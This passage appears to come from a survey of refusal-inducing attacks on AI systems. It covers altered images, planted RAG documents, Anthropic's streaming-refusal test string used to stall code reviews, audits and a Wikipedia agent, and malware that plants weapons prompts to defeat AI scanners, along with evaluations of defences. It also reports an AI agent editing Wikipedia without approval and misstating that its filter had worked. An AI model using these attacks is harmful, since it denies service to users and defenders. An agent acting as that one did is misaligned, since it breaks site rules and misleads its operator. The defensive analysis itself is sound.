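Altered pictures can fool guard models, and they can also make the main model refuse. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, changed pictures almost imperceptibly so that models would refuse harmless questions about them. They imagine a company publishing such pictures to make a competitor's product look bad. With access to the parameters of four open models, they achieved an average refusal rate of 88% even without knowing what users would ask. As with guard models, the attack transferred poorly, and models they hadn't targeted almost never refused. Adding random noise to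 the pictures weakened the attack but lowered one model's accuracy from 92% to about 80%.

### Screening documents and checking refusals

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, makes gibberish easy to detect. Shafran and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 291 for their blocking documents and 16 for legitimate ones. Suo and colleagues found that perplexity also helps detect MutedRAG's documents, probably because their parts fit together badly. TabooRAG's documents read like ordinary prose, and their scores overlap with those of legitimate documents.

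Rewording each question before the search cut jamming to 16% or less, but it also affects users who aren't under attack. Between 5% and 14% of rewordings lost an answer that the original question would have got, and 6% to 10% gained one. In one case, GPT-4 reworded a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B took it to be about Passover.

Fetching more documents weakens some attacks and strengthens others. Fetching ten instead of three reduced jamming on Vicuna-7B from 72% to 26%, since more legitimate text surrounded the planted string, but fetching more documents makes MutedRAG and TabooRAG more successful. Training models to ignore instructions in documents is also unreliable. StruQ, which does this, weakened planted instructions but often made jamming more effective. SecAlign, a similar method, held jamming to 20% or less, though it may also lead a model to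 ignore instructions it should follow.

Li and colleagues tried six defences against TabooRAG on GPT-5.2. One reworded the question, and another ran Prompt-Guard on everything the retriever fetched. A consistency check had GPT-5.2 score each fetched document for relevance and discarded those with low scores. Refusal verification checked whether the documents supported the refusal. The remaining two were small classifiers that screened new documents before they entered the database, one for plausibility and the other for resemblance to fake news. The table gives the percentage of questions that TabooRAG still blocked.

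| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| Rewording the question | 74.1 | 43.8 | 95.4 |
| Prompt-Guard | 76.9 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
| Consistency check | 71.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 |
| Refusal verification | 75.9 | 66.0 | 93.8 |
| Plausibility screening | 75.0 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
| Fake-news screening | 53.7 | 67.3 | 76.9 |

The consistency check achieves little because the attacker deliberately makes the document relevant. Refusal verification fails because the verifier reads the same forged notice as the model and accepts it as a reason to refuse. To catch the forgery, the verifier would have to check whether the court ever issued such a notice, but none of the six defences uses information from outside the documents.

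In three cases the attack succeeded more often with a defence than without one. A filter that screens everything the retriever fetches can remove honest documents and leave the planted one, so the model is less likely to answer. A defence that rewords the question can bring it closer to the planted document, whose paragraphs also open with rewordings of the question. The increases are small, between 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points. The undefended attack's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.2 points across repeated runs, so some of the increases may be due to chance.

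Fake-news screening helped most on Natural Questions, but it also rejects honest documents. Li and colleagues set both classifiers to pass about 95% of these, so a website that received 10,000 honest contributions would turn away about 500. The attack would still block more than half of the targeted questions.

Stronger cleaning of fetched documents also removes useful material. Liang and colleagues found that a program that condenses the documents removed their false warnings, but in other tests it also cut details needed for a full answer. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied planted documents that cause wrong answers. It found that copying the question into a document makes that document easy to filter out, so its attack hides the hostile text among harmless passages. TrustRAG, a defence that groups similar documents and erases suspicious ones, made the attack less successful,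 but it also made the system substantially worse at answering questions that depend on retrieved documents.

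## The test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic's developer documentation included a line of text that made Claude refuse on demand. Until 2026, an attacker could use it instead of a search program or a forged court notice.

Anthropic published the line for testing. Software built on Claude often streams its answers, showing each piece to the user as the model produces it. Since the Claude 4 models, classifiers (programs that check text against Anthropic's usage policy) have been able to cut off a streamed answer partway through. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explained that the response then ends with a label, the stop reason, set to "refusal", and includes no message for the user. The developer's software has to detect the label, handle the unfinished answer and supply its own message.

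Developers needed a dependable way to check that their software did all this. Without the test string, they would have had to write a request that broke the rules and hope the classifier reacted. The string gave the same result every time, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. It consisted of a few capitalised words stating its purpose, followed by 64 random-looking digits and letters, so nobody would type it by accident.

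When this string triggered a refusal, Anthropic's system was doing what the documentation promised, so the refusal was not a false positive like Llama Guard's. But the system also reacted when the string arrived in text that the developer hadn't written. Frichette calls this a risk in how developers feed untrusted text to Claude, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. That seems too generous to Anthropic, which could have made the test a separate setting in the request, so that no web page or document could trigger it.

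### How one comment could stall a code review

Suppose a company has Claude review every proposed change to its software. Outsiders can propose changes, and one outsider wants to stop the reviews.

1. The outsider pastes the test string into a comment in the code, a note for human readers that computers skip.
2. The company's review program joins its own instructions, the changed file and the discussion so far, and sends everything to Claude.
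3. The response ends with the stop reason "refusal". It may contain the first few words of a review, or nothing.
4. The program receives what looks like a successful reply. A later version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that refusals arrive with the web's standard code for success, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss them.
5. Someone asks for another review. The program sends the whole history again so that Claude can follow the discussion. The history still contains the string, so Claude refuses again.

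The refusals continue until someone removes the entry that triggers them or clears the history. In a group chat, one participant can end the conversation for everyone in the same way.

The damage depends on what the program does when it gets no review. If it holds the change back, the outsider has stopped the work. If it treats a missing review as approval, it merges the outsider's code unread. A program that keeps one shared history for all changes would also stop reviewing everyone else's.

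Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* focuses on unread material. In many automated audits, the model's reply determines which checks run next. If the document under audit contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks, and the audit ends without collecting evidence. Olejnik adds that the record can look like a normal completion. He doesn't report a case of this, but the scenario is realistic, because in Anthropic's hosted agent service a refused turn can carry the same stop reason as an ordinary finished turn, and the separate field for refusal details is sometimes empty.

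Frichette describes a related use in services with many customers, where a customer could put the string into their own sessions to escape an automated compliance check. The string also revealed which company's model a service used, since only Claude reacted to it.

### Site owners who didn't want Claude to read their pages

Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their writing. Kyle Kingsbury, a programmer who blogs as Aphyr, added it to every page of his site, hoping to reduce the spam he got from language models. He published a screenshot in which Claude, asked about one of his pages, paused the chat with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it.

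In his informal tests, Claude ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs and in the page's header, and stopped only when the string was between the tags that mark text as computer code. One of his readers had tried the string without those tags and seen no effect. He also found that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so a newly added string could take days to work.

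Kingsbury did not report whether the spam decreased. The string could have deterred only spammers who used Claude, and it couldn't stop an ordinary program from copying the page.

Others found that the string could stop Claude by accident. In January 2026, Lizzie Moratti (morattisec) reported that giving Claude a link to Anthropic's documentation page and asking what the page was seemed to be enough to stop it, presumably because the page contained the string. The following month, cerement (2026) put the string on a personal web page in *of agents and refusals* and noted that it had been circulating for a couple of days.

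Whether this counts as an attack depends partly on who loses the service. A blogger who plants the string is refusing to let Claude read the blog, but a visitor who asks Claude to summarise it loses the whole conversation, including the parts about other things. In a Hacker News thread about hiding similar triggers in open-source projects, one commenter thought that people who use AI on a project that asks them not to deserved it. Another objected that sabotaging people who want to build on the code is against the spirit of open source. A third asked about people who only use AI to understand the code.

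### An agent that kept stopping

The best-documented case involves Tom, an AI agent built on Claude that edited Wikipedia in March 2026 without the approval the site requires for bots. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognised its articles as machine-written. One of them then posted the string on the agent's talk page, where editors leave messages for it. The agent stopped posting, and another editor formally blocked it.

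*The Refusal String Attack*, a post by clawtom on the agent's own blog, reports that the session ended each time a scheduled program fetched the talk page. There was no error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours of debugging. The logs recorded usage policy violations, which made it look as if the agent had misbehaved, so its operator removed its goal of editing Wikipedia. That didn't help, because the stored history from earlier runs already contained the string. He eventually had to clear that history too and add code to replace the string before it reached the model.

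A language model wrote this account about itself, so its details may be unreliable, but outside evidence supports the outline. When an editor posted the string again several days later, the agent carried on and complained about it. The Wikipedian reports that the editor then found, in the public record of the agent's code, a change made between the two attempts. *The Interrogation* (clawtom, 2026) mentions only that the string had no effect, which fits the later attempt but leaves out the agent's earlier failure.

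The editors saw the string as a way to enforce their site's rules against an unapproved bot, while the agent called it harassment and targeted interference in its complaint. Posting it required no technical access, because anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page.

### The patch, and malware that uses other triggers

By May 2026 the string no longer worked, according to Frichette, who credits a patch by Anthropic. Around the end of April, a commenter on Hacker News had found that Claude Opus 4.7 continued the conversation and repeated the string. This is weak evidence, since the commenter was anonymous and tried one model, but it agrees with Frichette's date. Anthropic seems not to have announced the change. A version of its *Streaming refusals* documentation with sample code for Opus 4.7 leaves the string out and offers no replacement. Developers can still test their software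 by giving it a made-up refusal.

Moratti had predicted that malware authors would put the string into their programs to prevent analysis, but the malware that security firms have described uses text about weapons instead. The Shai-Hulud sample that JFrog tested in June did this, and *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) reported the same trick in a campaign called Hades. The two reports appeared three days apart and may concern overlapping activity.

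A separate case followed in August. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, covered a malicious Windows script with a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon in a code comment. The script was written to download another program, MATCHBOIL. ESET, the security company that found the script, named the technique in *GuardBreaker*. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) links the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and notes that public reports don't identify any model or security product that it defeated. The script is therefore evidence of what the attackers intended, whereas a similar text did stop some models in JFrog's tests.

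By October the practice was common enough that *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) gave it a general name, "AI-analysis evasion", for any attempt by malware authors to obstruct analysis by AI.

Refusals triggered by weapons text are much harder to prevent than those triggered by the test string. Anthropic could disable the string without weakening any protection, because its only purpose was testing. A filter must still catch requests about nuclear weapons, so the vendor has to make it distinguish a request from a file that merely contains one. Cohen points out that a guardrail evaluates the whole input at once, so the planted text would block a scanner that reads whole files even if the text came at the end.

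### Defences that still work without a known string

The most direct defence was to remove the string from untrusted text before Claude read it, but even this was easy to get wrong. In January 2026, Peter Steinberger added such a filter to Clawdbot, an assistant that people can message from WhatsApp and similar apps. A session log published on Traces shows that the filter removed the string from the user's latest message but not from the stored history.

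The accompanying test was probably useless. It sent the string's opening words with a random ending and checked that Claude still replied. In the same log, a model replied normally to the opening words alone, so the test would probably have passed even with the filter switched off.

Tom's account proposed a filter for web pages and search results in NanoClaw, the software the agent ran on. The proposal, *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (clawtom, 2026), said that the filter had already caught a live attack. A reviewer found that this version did nothing. It returned the cleaned text under a label that the surrounding software didn't recognise, so the original still reached the model. The operator's separate change to the code must have protected the agent.

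The reviewer also warned that an attacker could evade the filter by adding a space or changing a letter. An altered string would probably not trigger a refusal, though, so this weakness matters less than it seems. The filter has no value against other triggers, because they don't depend on an exact string. An attacker can word a request about weapons in countless ways, and a forged court notice contains no telltale phrase.

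Detecting the refusal and pruning the history works whatever the trigger was, provided the software can recognise a refusal, which has become easier. Anthropic's *Stop reasons* explains that software built with the company's agent toolkit can now read the stop reason directly, whereas developers previously had to scan the stream for it. Refusals now usually come with a policy category and a short explanation. These could still mislead an operator, because a category such as "cyber" describes the text that triggered the classifier but does not identify who put it there.

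The stop reason doesn't mark refusals that the model itself writes, which arrive as ordinary text. Blocking documents like TabooRAG's get the model itself to refuse, so software that checks only the stop reason would miss the refusals they cause.

Pruning everything discards legitimate work, while pruning one entry requires knowing which one to remove. An agent that later fetches the same page will stop again, so the operator also has to block the source. The agent's blog suggests fetching pages in a separate process, so that a trigger ends only that process. This should help against any trigger, as long as a model in the separate process reads the page and passes on only what the main session needs.

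Anthropic now recommends retrying a refused request on a different Claude model, since the same model will usually refuse again. Switching Claude models would have done little against the test string, which worked on them generally. The string would not have affected another company's model, and some other companies' models also read the malware that stopped Claude in JFrog's test. Switching companies helps less against forged warnings, which often work on several companies' models.

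If no model will answer, the software can pass the case to a person or apply a fixed rule. For the code review, a sensible rule would hold back only the change that caused the refusal and let the others proceed. Olejnik recommends marking such an item as "assessment incomplete". Holding the change back prevents an attacker from getting code approved unread, but anyone who can submit many changes can still overwhelm the human reviewers.

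Frichette also advises setting alerts for spikes in refusals and isolating sessions with repeated refusals. An alert would have shortened the search for the fault in Tom's case, since the same scheduled task kept failing. It would do little against malware, because one unread file is enough for an attack to succeed. But the planted text can help defenders detect malware, because a legitimate software package has no reason to open with a request for a nuclear weapon. Cohen suggests treating any attempt to manipulate the scanner as a warning sign. The JFrog sample had other warning signs that could be spotted without AI. It was presented as containing only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, but it started a program as soon as someone installed it.
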